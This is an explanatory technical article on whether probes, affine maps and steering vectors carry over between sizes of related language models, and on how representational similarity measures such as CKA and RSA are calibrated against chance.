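# How internal representations carry over between sizes of related language models and between tasks

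## Model families, hidden states and four kinds of transfer

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how probable each possible next token is, given any stretch of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers often release a model in several sizes, from a few hundred million parameters to hundreds of billions, where parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that come from one developer and share an architecture, a tokenizer and most of their training data. As it turns text into probabilities, each model computes long intermediate vectors of numbers, which researchers can record, compare across sizes and alter while the model runs.

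Transfer between model sizes matters largely because small models take less compute to study. If the vectors inside a small model resemble those inside a model many times its size in the same family, a classifier or a control built on the small one might also work on the large one. Otherwise, researchers have to re-establish every finding about a model's internals at each new size.

### From a token to a hidden state

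Take a short product review: "The strap broke after two days." The tokenizer cuts it into tokens, and the model looks up each token in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. In Pythia 410M, a 410-million-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, that vector has 1,024 numbers. It then goes through 24 layers, and each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write the step as

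$$h_{l+1}(x) = h_l(x) + F_l(h_l(x))$$

where $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ and $F_l$ is everything the layer computes from it.

The hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector for one token at one layer. The model's width is the length of this vector, and its depth is the number of layers. The residual stream is the running sum that the layers add to. $F_l$ has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the state at "broke" can depend on "strap". A feed-forward network handles each token separately. Pythia runs the two parts side by side, while OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, adds the attention output first and then the feed-forward output. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into logits, one score per vocabulary entry, and the model computes the probabilities from them.

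This procedure does not determine what a given coordinate, such as number 17, stands for. Shuffling the 1,024 coordinates of Pythia 410M and reordering every weight to match would leave the model's probabilities for every text unchanged, but a classifier that relied on coordinate 17 would then receive a different value. Training starts from random weights, so two models can learn much the same thing and still store it in a different order, or in different mixtures of coordinates. The choice of coordinates is called a basis.

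The 13B and 32B OLMo 2 models (B for billion parameters) both have hidden states with 5,120 coordinates, so one could subtract one model's hidden state from the other's, number by number. The result would mean very little. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that training began from random weights, so the same coordinate need not represent the same thing in both models. The 13B model also has 40 layers and the 32B has 64, so layer 20 is halfway through the first and less than a third of the way through the second. Larger models in a family do not always have more layers. Pythia 1.0B has 16 layers and Pythia 410M has 24, and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B has 28.

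*Wiring Beats Blending* (Yenugula, 2026) tested how well the hidden states of Pythia 1.4B predict those of Pythia 410M. Both models have 24 layers, but their widths are 2,048 and 1,024. The best linear map explained 84% of the variance on held-out text. A map limited to rotation and uniform scaling still explained 72%, so most of the relation is a change of basis. The 84% figure is for states pooled over whole passages and may overstate the match at any single token. The weights match far less well. Even for the token tables, whose rows represent the same tokens in both models, a linear map explained only 25% of the variance on the input side and 39% on the output side.

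### How developers make a family

Pythia offers the cleanest comparison between model sizes. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained eight models, from 70M (million) to 12B (billion) parameters, each from scratch on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text. All eight received the same data in the same order and in batches of the same size. Learning rates ranged from 0.001 for the smallest model down to 0.00012 for the largest, so size is not quite the only difference. The stated sizes include the token tables, but only 19 million of the 70M model's parameters lie outside them, and Biderman and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters outside the tables for most analyses.

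OLMo 2's training is nearly as open but less uniform across model sizes. The 7B, 13B and 32B models drew on the same pretraining mix but trained on totals of 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion tokens. Walsh and colleagues then ran the final stage of training several times for each model and averaged the resulting weights. Training also varied by size in OLMo 2's successor, whose 32B model had a different learning-rate schedule from the 7B and double the batch size, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

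The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) covers seven open sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, that share a vocabulary and a corpus of 18 trillion tokens. It describes no pretraining step in which one size is cut down from another or trained to match another's probabilities. However, the corpus includes synthetic text that Alibaba's team generated with an older 72B model, so every size may have inherited some traits from that model. The sizes in the next generation are more closely linked, as the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) credits "Strong-to-Weak Distillation" for the reasoning ability of its lightweight models.

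Distillation means training a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Ordinary training rewards the student for the one token that actually came next, whereas distillation supplies the teacher's whole spread of probabilities as the target. According to Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024), the 2B and 9B models of that family learned this way, and only the 27B model trained from scratch on text. At each position in the text, training lowers the quantity

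$$-\sum_{v} q(v)\,\log s(v)$$

in which $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $q(v)$ is the probability the teacher gives to $v$ as the next token, and $s(v)$ is the student's. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The gain is large enough to explain the method's popularity. In a trial with a 2B student and 500 billion tokens, distillation from a 7B teacher raised the average over three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7.

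*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's 8B, 70B and 405B models, where the largest helped to improve the smaller ones only after pretraining. For the later 1B and 3B models, *Llama 3.2* (2024) reports that Meta pruned the existing Llama 3.1 8B, removing parts of the network in a single pass, and then trained what was left on the logits of the 8B and 70B models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral pruned a larger parent model and distilled the result, then pruned and distilled again, with the parent as teacher at every step.

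The table gives dimensions for four model families. The Llama figures come from *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), a study that ran those models on physics equations.

| Model | Layers | Width | Where the weights came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | From scratch |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | From scratch, same data and order |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5,120 | From scratch, same data and order |
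| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | From scratch |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 5,120 | From scratch, more tokens |
| OLMo 2 32B | 64 | 5,120 | From scratch, more tokens again |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | Distilled from a larger model |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | Distilled from a larger model |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 4,608 | From scratch |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | Pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, then distilled |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | Pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, then distilled |
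| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | Pretrained on text |

### Inherited similarity

These origins affect what a similarity between models can prove. Many researchers want to know whether models converge, meaning that separate training runs arrive at similar representations because of the data or the task. Llama 3.2 1B is a poor test of convergence because it began as a cut-down copy of the 8B model, so the two were already somewhat similar before the 1B model's own training started. Two Pythia sizes are a much better test, but they share every training document, so a match between them can't show that models trained on different text would converge.

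Pruning and distillation probably make models alike in different ways. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) scored small GPT-2-style models on whether their weights descended from a given original. Pruned and fine-tuned descendants scored high. Distilled students scored about 0.002, close to unrelated models, and picked the same top token as their teacher only 1.4 percentage points more often than an independently trained model did. On that evidence, Llama 3.2 1B should resemble its parent much more than Gemma 2 2B resembles its teacher. But the experiment used tiny models and compared weights and outputs, not hidden states. Google distilled Gemma 2 2B on two trillion tokens, and how similar that much distillation makes the hidden states is an open question.

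Research samples can easily mix independently trained models with models derived from others. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares 23 models from six families. Three of its four Mistral models descend from a 24B parent, and both of its Gemma 2 models are distilled. Agreement between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B is therefore stronger evidence of convergence than agreement between two Mistral sizes.

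High similarity between two models also doesn't show that they have a common origin. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), scores from 0 to 1 how closely the pattern of similarities among a set of inputs in one model matches the pattern in another. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), every pair of unrelated pretrained models scored above 0.5, a level below which earlier work had called models unrelated. Versions with random weights averaged 0.46. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports the opposite ordering, with 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones, and interprets this as a sign that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. The results differ on whether training makes models more or less similar. The choice of models, inputs or estimator could each explain the difference (the first paper corrected for a known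 bias in CKA). Both untrained baselines are well above zero, so a CKA score means little without a score for untrained models in the same setup.

### Probes, maps, steering vectors and dictionaries

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input or output from hidden states. The usual kind multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score. The language model stays frozen. If a probe can predict the property on examples it was not trained on, the property is decodable.

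AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two favourable reviews scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two unfavourable ones 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of a favourable and an unfavourable review, three are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe carried over to another model can keep a high AUROC even when its cut-off between "favourable" and "unfavourable" is badly wrong.

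An affine map converts the hidden states of one model, the source model, into those of another, the target model, by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector, $h \mapsto hP + b$. For a map from Pythia 410M to Pythia 1.4B, $P$ has 1,024 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 2.1 million numbers. Researchers fit these numbers to the hidden states that both models produce on the same text.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to hidden states during generation to change what the model writes. A common recipe subtracts one average from another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, averaged hidden states over tokens in a target language, subtracted the average over English tokens and used the difference to make a model answer in that language. (Their version sets the component along the direction to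 a fixed value instead of simply adding to it.)

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes which entries are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds those entries together. It is trained to reconstruct the hidden state accurately with few active entries. Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries for Pythia 160M, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, and the largest dictionary had at least 32,768 entries. Researchers hope that individual entries correspond to things a person can name, which individual coordinates of the hidden state seldom do.

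### Three tasks

The review of the broken strap is an example from sentiment classification. Its label is "negative", which a reader can tell from the words alone.

Science questions come from SciQ, a multiple-choice benchmark that Biderman and colleagues also ran on Pythia. A question in its style is "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?", with the options oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. Here the label depends on a fact about the world. One can try to decode either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, which can differ on hard questions.

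Human preference data consists of comparisons. For example, two responses to the question "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" might be "Blot it, rinse it in cold water, then soak it with detergent before washing" and "Wine stains are common and can be annoying. Try washing the shirt." A person ranks the first higher. That label depends on both responses and partly on the person who chose, so neither response has a correct score on its own.

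### What "transfer" can mean

Suppose a researcher has a few thousand labelled reviews and two Pythia models, with 410M and 1.4B parameters. "Sentiment transfers between sizes" could then describe at least four different findings.

The researcher might train a separate probe on each model and find that both work. Sentiment is then decodable at both sizes, but the two models could still store it in unrelated ways, because each probe learned its own weights in its own basis.

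Or the researcher might use no labels and check whether reviews that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. If they do, the two models have similar geometry. Topic, length and style all affect the distances between reviews, often more than sentiment does, so two models can match well overall and still differ in the few directions that separate praise from complaint.

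A stronger claim is that a probe trained on one model works on the other. The 410M probe takes 1,024 numbers as input, but the 1.4B model's hidden states have 2,048, so they must first be converted, usually with an affine map. Chen and colleagues mapped hidden states from Pythia 160M to the size used by Pythia 70M, then applied a probe from the smaller model without retraining it. Its average accuracy over eight classification datasets was close to that of a probe trained directly on the larger model.

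The remaining claim is that a direction from one model changes the other's behaviour. Bello and colleagues mapped a steering vector from Gemma's 2B model into the 9B model and got text about dogs from an unrelated prompt. Probe results can't establish this kind of effect, because a probe may detect information that later layers never use. When Chen and colleagues moved language vectors between the same two Gemma 2 sizes, steering worked about as well as with the larger model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others. None of this covers weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from labels produced by a small one, because the two models' hidden states need not match at all.

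Transfer between tasks is a separate question that arises even within a single model. A probe trained on the sentiment of reviews could score the two answers about the wine stain, and it might do better than chance on such pairs simply because people tend to like a warmer tone. That would show some overlap between sentiment and preference in the model's hidden states, but not that the probe had found what makes an answer useful. A quick check would be to compare its scores for a blunt but correct answer and a friendly but wrong one.

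## Why models of different sizes might share a representation

An affine map can carry a sentiment probe from Pythia 410M to Pythia 1.4B only if a matrix can convert one model's representation of sentiment into the other's. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. Most arguments for expecting it start from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that properties of a text correspond to directions in a single model's space of hidden states.

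### Properties as directions

Researchers call such a property a feature. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $w_i$, and the hidden state for a text $x$ is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$h(x) = \sum_i c_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $c_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that text. The model may compute these strengths in a very nonlinear way, since only the last step, from strengths to hidden state, has to be linear. If complaint has such a direction, we can look for it with a probe and add more of it with a steering vector.

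The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". How well this arithmetic works depends heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early benchmark but under 30% in a larger one.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is almost certainly false. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week around a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't. Lee and colleagues therefore want the claim stated for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. Their example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and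 "white" discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, because the model represented the discs linearly by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows, in a simplified model of language, that next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour representing concepts as directions. The argument covers only the last layer, though, and it is still unexplained why the clearest experimental evidence comes from the middle layers.

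### More features than dimensions

Pythia 410M has 1,024 numbers per hidden state and surely has to represent more than 1,024 properties of text. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like weak activity in others. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts.

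Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

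A narrow model can either drop the less important features or keep them with more interference between features. This matters for transfer because, if small models mostly keep the less important features, a small model and a large one could represent much the same set. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers some indirect support for this second possibility, because in toy models with heavy superposition the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width.

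According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that reads back every combination of active features from superposition needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once. A nonlinear decoder can work with less width. Whether large language models use superposition is also unsettled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that single neurons can respond to several unrelated things even in networks with enough room for every feature.

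### Universality and the Platonic hypothesis

Universality is the further claim that two models have the same features. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of it. Strong universality holds that the same features, and the same circuits connecting them, arise in all models trained in similar ways. If so, researchers could draw up the "periodic table" of features that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

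The most ambitious version is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They give three reasons to expect more convergence as models grow:

- Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so broader training leaves less room to differ.
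- If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it.
- Training favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to strengthen with size.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Events happen in sequence, and each kind of observation, such as images or words, is a one-to-one recoding of the events. A learner then trains to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. At the optimum, the inner product of the vectors for observations $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

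$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. One-to-one recoding leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a learner that sees only images and one that sees only words arrive at the same pattern of similarities.

Huh and colleagues accept that agreement may be capped by the weaker model, because real observations lose information and real models have limited capacity. This is the concern when a 410M model is used in place of a 12B one. Their agreement score between language and vision models reached 0.16 out of a possible 1. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis is that models agree on all distances between inputs, while its main evidence covers only which inputs are nearest neighbours, a much weaker test.

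A separate argument relies only on the models' output probabilities, not on the reality their training data describes. A language model's logits are a matrix times its last hidden state. If two models gave identical probabilities for every text, their logits would be equal up to an added constant for each text, and (barring degenerate matrices) each model's last hidden state would be a linear function of the other's. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves a result of this kind for a large family of models. The premise of identical probabilities is roughly right for two training runs of one architecture on the same data, but less so for two sizes of model, whose probabilities differ. The argument also doesn't cover middle layers.

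### Deriving the transferability hypothesis

Bello and colleagues combine directions and universality into a hypothesis about models of different sizes, which they call Linear Representation Transferability. If two models share a tokenizer and training data, some layer of one should be an affine function of some layer of the other on any text similar to the training data. They derive this as follows, with hidden states written as column vectors so that matrices multiply from the left.

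Suppose there is one universal set of $n$ features, each a vector of $D$ numbers, where $D$ exceeds the width of either model. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $W_U$. A text $x$ activates them with strengths $c(x)$, most of which are zero, and this gives a universal state

$$u(x) = W_U^\top c(x)$$

Each model holds a compressed copy. The source model applies a matrix $P_S^\top$ that turns $D$ numbers into $d_S$, its width, and the target model does the same with $P_T^\top$ and $d_T$:

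$$h_S(x) = P_S^\top u(x) + b_S, \qquad h_T(x) = P_T^\top u(x) + b_T$$

To get from the source to the target, first undo the source's compression and then apply the target's. The tool for undoing it is the pseudoinverse, written $^+$, which reverses a matrix as far as possible. The result is

$$h_T(x) = A\,h_S(x) + p, \qquad A = P_T^\top (P_S^\top)^+, \qquad p = b_T - A\,b_S$$

The weak point is "as far as possible". Because $D$ is larger than $d_S$, many universal states produce the same source state, and the pseudoinverse returns the shortest of them. This is $\Pi_S u(x)$, the part of $u(x)$ inside the subspace that the source model keeps. The mapped state therefore misses the true one by

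$$P_T^\top (I - \Pi_S)\, u(x)$$

This error is zero only when the target also discards whatever the source discarded. It can't be zero for every text if the target is wider and uses its full width, and the features span the whole universal space. Bello and colleagues remark that several maps may be valid when the source is the narrower model, but the bigger problem is that all of them may be inexact.

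The derivation also explicitly requires both models to activate the same features with the same strength on the same text. This is a strong assumption when the larger model is better at the task.

### A toy case with three features

Let the three features be praise, formality and sarcasm, with one universal dimension for each. The large model keeps all three dimensions and the small one keeps only praise and formality. A sarcastic review has strengths of 2, 1 and 3, so its hidden state is $(2, 1, 3)$ in the large model and $(2, 1)$ in the small one. The two maps are

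$$A_{\text{down}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{up}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Mapping from the large model to the small one gives $(2, 1)$, which is exact, but mapping from the small model to the large one gives $(2, 1, 0)$, which loses the sarcasm. A better map wouldn't recover it, because a sincere review with the same praise and formality has the same hidden state in the small model.

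Fitting the map to data can hide the loss of information. Suppose sarcasm in the training text averages half the strength of praise, whatever the formality. Least squares will then put 0.5 in the bottom left corner of $A_{\text{up}}$ and predict a sarcasm of 1 for this review. The average error falls because praise and sarcasm are correlated in the data, but the map still can't detect sarcasm. It would also turn a steering vector for praise, $(1, 0)$, into $(1, 0, 0.5)$, which would make the large model's text more sarcastic as well.

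Suppose instead that the small model stores all three features in superposition, as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another in its two dimensions. A text with sarcasm of strength 3 and no other feature then maps up to $(-1, -1, 2)$ instead of $(0, 0, 3)$. Setting the negative numbers to zero and multiplying by 1.5 recovers the correct values exactly. This works at any strength as long as only one feature is active, and no affine map can do the same. A poor linear fit from small to large may therefore mean that the small model lacks a feature, or only that it stores the feature too compactly for a linear map to recover.

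A matrix can correct for some differences in strength, such as a doubling of every strength in the large model, but not for all of them. Suppose the large model represents praise in "not bad at all" and the small model does not. The small model then has the same state for that phrase as for neutral text, so again no map can separate them.

The framework thus predicts that maps from large to small will fit better than the reverse, provided the large model keeps most of what the small one keeps. Finding that asymmetry would be weak confirmation, because a wider source also gives the regression more inputs. A fair comparison needs a control, such as the same two architectures with random weights.

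Bello and colleagues offer one direct check of the shared feature space. They took sparse autoencoder dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and 2B, each with 16,384 entries, and fitted a matrix to turn each 9B entry into the 2B entry with the same number. The total error was about 114, which they regard as small. But designers of sparse autoencoders typically fix the length of each entry at 1, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. If these dictionaries follow that practice, the error for two unrelated dictionaries would be about

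$$\sqrt{16384}\times\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{3584}{16384}} \approx 113$$

where 3,584 is the width of the 9B model. An error of 114 would then be no better than chance. That wouldn't be surprising, since two separately trained dictionaries have no reason to number their entries alike. Random matrices gave much larger errors in the same test, but they are a fair baseline only if their rows were equally short. The test also ran from large to small, the easier direction. The hypothesis may still be right, but its support has to come from maps fitted to hidden states and from steering.

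### A proof for linear networks

In one simplified setting, convergence is a theorem. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study networks whose layers only multiply by matrices:

$$f(x) = M^O W_D \cdots W_1 M^I x$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ to $W_D$ but not the two outer matrices, which can be any invertible matrices and stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in width, depth and starting weights, and may receive differently transformed versions of the inputs. After training by stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps on random batches of data, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale.

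The noise in training makes it favor solutions whose representations match. Low error alone would not have this effect. One can insert any invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next without changing the output, so nearly all the solutions with the lowest error have representations that don't match. But taking finite steps on random batches acts like a small penalty on the size of the gradients, and among the solutions with the lowest error, those with the smallest gradients have representations that are identical up to rotation. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) shows the effect in two linear networks trained on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits.

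A transformer breaks several of the theorem's conditions. Its attention and feed-forward layers are nonlinear. The proof assumes that prediction errors don't depend on the input, but the next word is much easier to guess in some texts than in others. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, destroys the perfect match even in the linear case. The middle layers in the theorem's solution all match because they only rotate their input, while a transformer's middle layers do far more.

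For model sizes, the theorem's most important condition is that both networks are wide enough to compute the target function exactly. It therefore excludes the loss shown in the toy case, which occurs when the smaller network is too narrow.

Real models also differ by more than a rotation. In Yenugula's Pythia comparison, an unconstrained linear map did better than rotation and scaling. The gap was wider in *Linear operators between language model families*, an online code repository that compares models from different developers. There, rotation explained 22% of the variance and an unconstrained linear map explained 46%.

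### Reasons to expect differences

Larger models may have features that smaller ones lack. When Elhage and colleagues' tiny networks lacked room for every feature, they dropped the least important ones first. A small language model could likewise drop a rare property, such as sarcasm in film reviews, early on. One of the researchers' working definitions even mentions network size. It describes a feature as a property to which a *sufficiently large* network will reliably devote a neuron.

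Two models can also reach the same answers in different ways. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on the composition rules of finite groups, a family of tasks that includes addition on a clock face with 113 hours. For that task, networks place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/113$, for a few whole numbers $k$, and then combine the angles. Any $k$ from 1 to 56 gives correct sums. Across their tasks, networks consistently learned this kind of algorithm, but which versions they learned, and how many, varied with the random starting weights. This is evidence for weak universality over strong. It also shows a limit of linear maps. If one network uses $k=5$ and another uses $k=9$, their coordinates are uncorrelated over the 113 possible inputs, so a linear map from one to the other would explain none of the variance even though both networks add perfectly.

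Language models have far more to learn than clock arithmetic, which may leave them less freedom to form different representations, but the evidence is mixed. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that only 1–5% of neurons recur across GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. It also reports that sparse autoencoder features look much more alike across models, including models of different sizes.

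If large models mostly add features, maps from large to small should work well, and maps from small to large should fail on the added features. If models of different sizes compute the same answers in different ways, maps should fail in both directions, even on questions that both models answer correctly.

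## Comparing the geometry of small and large models

Researchers can compare the geometry of two models without fitting a map between them. They measure the distances between hidden states within each model, then compare the two sets of distances. The models can have different widths because each distance is measured within a single model.

### Four measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts with one matrix per model. Let $X$ hold the small model's hidden states for $n$ texts, one row per text, and let $Y$ hold the large model's, after subtracting the average of each column. The matrix $XX^\top$ then has one entry for every pair of texts, their inner product, and it has $n$ rows and $n$ columns whatever the model's width. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two matrices:

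$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\;\|YY^\top\|}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\;\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating the hidden states or scaling them all equally leaves the score unchanged, but stretching them along one direction changes it.

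Properties with high variance dominate CKA. Suppose two models each represent topic along one direction and sentiment along another, and topic has nine times the variance of sentiment. If the models agree perfectly on topic but not at all on sentiment, CKA is $81/(81+1)$, or about 0.99.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs of texts by distance in each model and computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Mutual nearest neighbours ignores most pairs. It lists the $k$ texts closest to text $i$ in each model, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the fraction that the two lists share:

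$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the directions along which each model's hidden states vary most. It then pairs directions across the models so that their values correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. Stretching the kept directions does not change this average, so SVCCA comes close to fitting a linear map.

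### Six sentences in two topics

These measures can disagree completely about the same two models. Take sentences a, b and c about luggage, and d, e and f about cooking. They form 15 pairs. In both models, the nine pairs that cross topics are the furthest apart and have the same ranks, 7 to 15. The six pairs within a topic have opposite ranks:

| Pair | Distance rank in the small model | Distance rank in the large model |
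|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | 6 |
| de | 2 | 5 |
| ac | 3 | 4 |
| df | 4 | 3 |
| bc | 5 | 2 |
| ef | 6 | 1 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 70, so the rank correlation that RSA reports is

$$1-\frac{6\times 70}{15\,(15^2-1)}=0.875$$

But every sentence has a new nearest neighbour. Sentence a was closest to b and is now closest to c, and the other five sentences change in the same way. The mutual nearest neighbours score is therefore 0 for $k=1$, but it is 1 for $k=2$ because each sentence's two nearest neighbours are still the other two sentences in its topic.

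A score of 0.875 looks like near-agreement, but these models disagree about everything except topic.

### Why larger models score higher by chance

A larger model can get higher similarity scores even when its representations are no more similar to another model's. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to width and depth.

For a fixed number of texts, the CKA score expected by chance rises with model width. If each of 1,024 texts has a random vector in each of two models, the expected CKA is about 0.5 when the vectors have 1,024 numbers and about 0.83 when they have 5,120. With that many coordinates, almost any two texts are nearly perpendicular in both models, so the two inner-product matrices look alike. Real hidden states vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance score without removing it. Mutual nearest neighbours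 barely has this problem because its chance score is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, which is just under 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 texts.

Researchers seldom know which layers of two models to compare, so many score every pair of layers and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Two models with the depth of Pythia 410M have 576 pairs, while two with the depth of Pythia 12B have 1,296.

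The correction works by shuffling. Gröger and colleagues assign one model's hidden states to the wrong texts, using the same shuffle at every layer, and recompute the best score over all pairs of layers. They repeat this a few hundred times and take roughly the 95th percentile as a threshold $\tau$. A raw score $s$ then becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose two small models score 0.60 against a threshold of 0.50, and two large ones score 0.84 against 0.80. Both calibrated scores are 0.20, and the apparent rise with size is gone. (Shuffling does not remove similarity that comes from the architecture. Two untrained models still respond to the same words in the same positions, so they can keep a high calibrated score.)

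Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model and 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, under which capable models converge only on which items are near each other.

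### Nearby texts and distant texts

Mutual nearest neighbours and CKA use different scales, so we can't tell by comparing their values whether two models agree more about nearby texts or distant ones. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, modified RSA to test this. They rank all pairs of sentences, as in ordinary RSA, but correlate the ranks only over pairs in which one sentence is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in at least one model. Raising $k$ adds more distant pairs until the score equals the ordinary RSA score. In the example with six sentences, setting $k=1$ leaves exactly the pairs within a topic, and the score is −1.

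Wu and Khosla ran 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, on two sets of 10,000 web sentences. Agreement between models was near 0.10 with 50 neighbours per sentence, about 0.31 with 2,000 neighbours, and about 0.53 over all pairs.

The gap between 0.10 and 0.53 is probably smaller than it looks. The rule keeps a pair if it is close in *either* model. If the models were unrelated, a pair that is close in one would be at a random distance in the other, and the correlation over such pairs would be about −0.6, not zero, so an agreement of 0.10 is well above chance. Wu and Khosla also tried weights that fade smoothly with distance in both models, which avoids this bias, and again found less agreement at short range. Some drop would occur anyway, because the distances for nearby pairs span a narrower range, which lowers the correlation. I still accept that agreement is lower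 at short range, but I don't trust the size of the gap.

Only five of the 120 possible model pairs are two sizes of the same model, so 0.53 may be lower than the figure for a single family.

Agreement stayed much higher when Wu and Khosla grouped sentences by shared linguistic properties. They used a language model to write 150 groups of 50 sentences for each of five properties, then computed ordinary RSA within each group.

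| What the sentences in a group share | RSA |
|---|---|
| The task or its correct response | 0.52 |
| Meaning, in different words | 0.50 |
| Nothing in particular (one sentence from each group) | 0.48 |
| Surrounding context | 0.46 |
| A relation, between different people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form, with different content | 0.33 |

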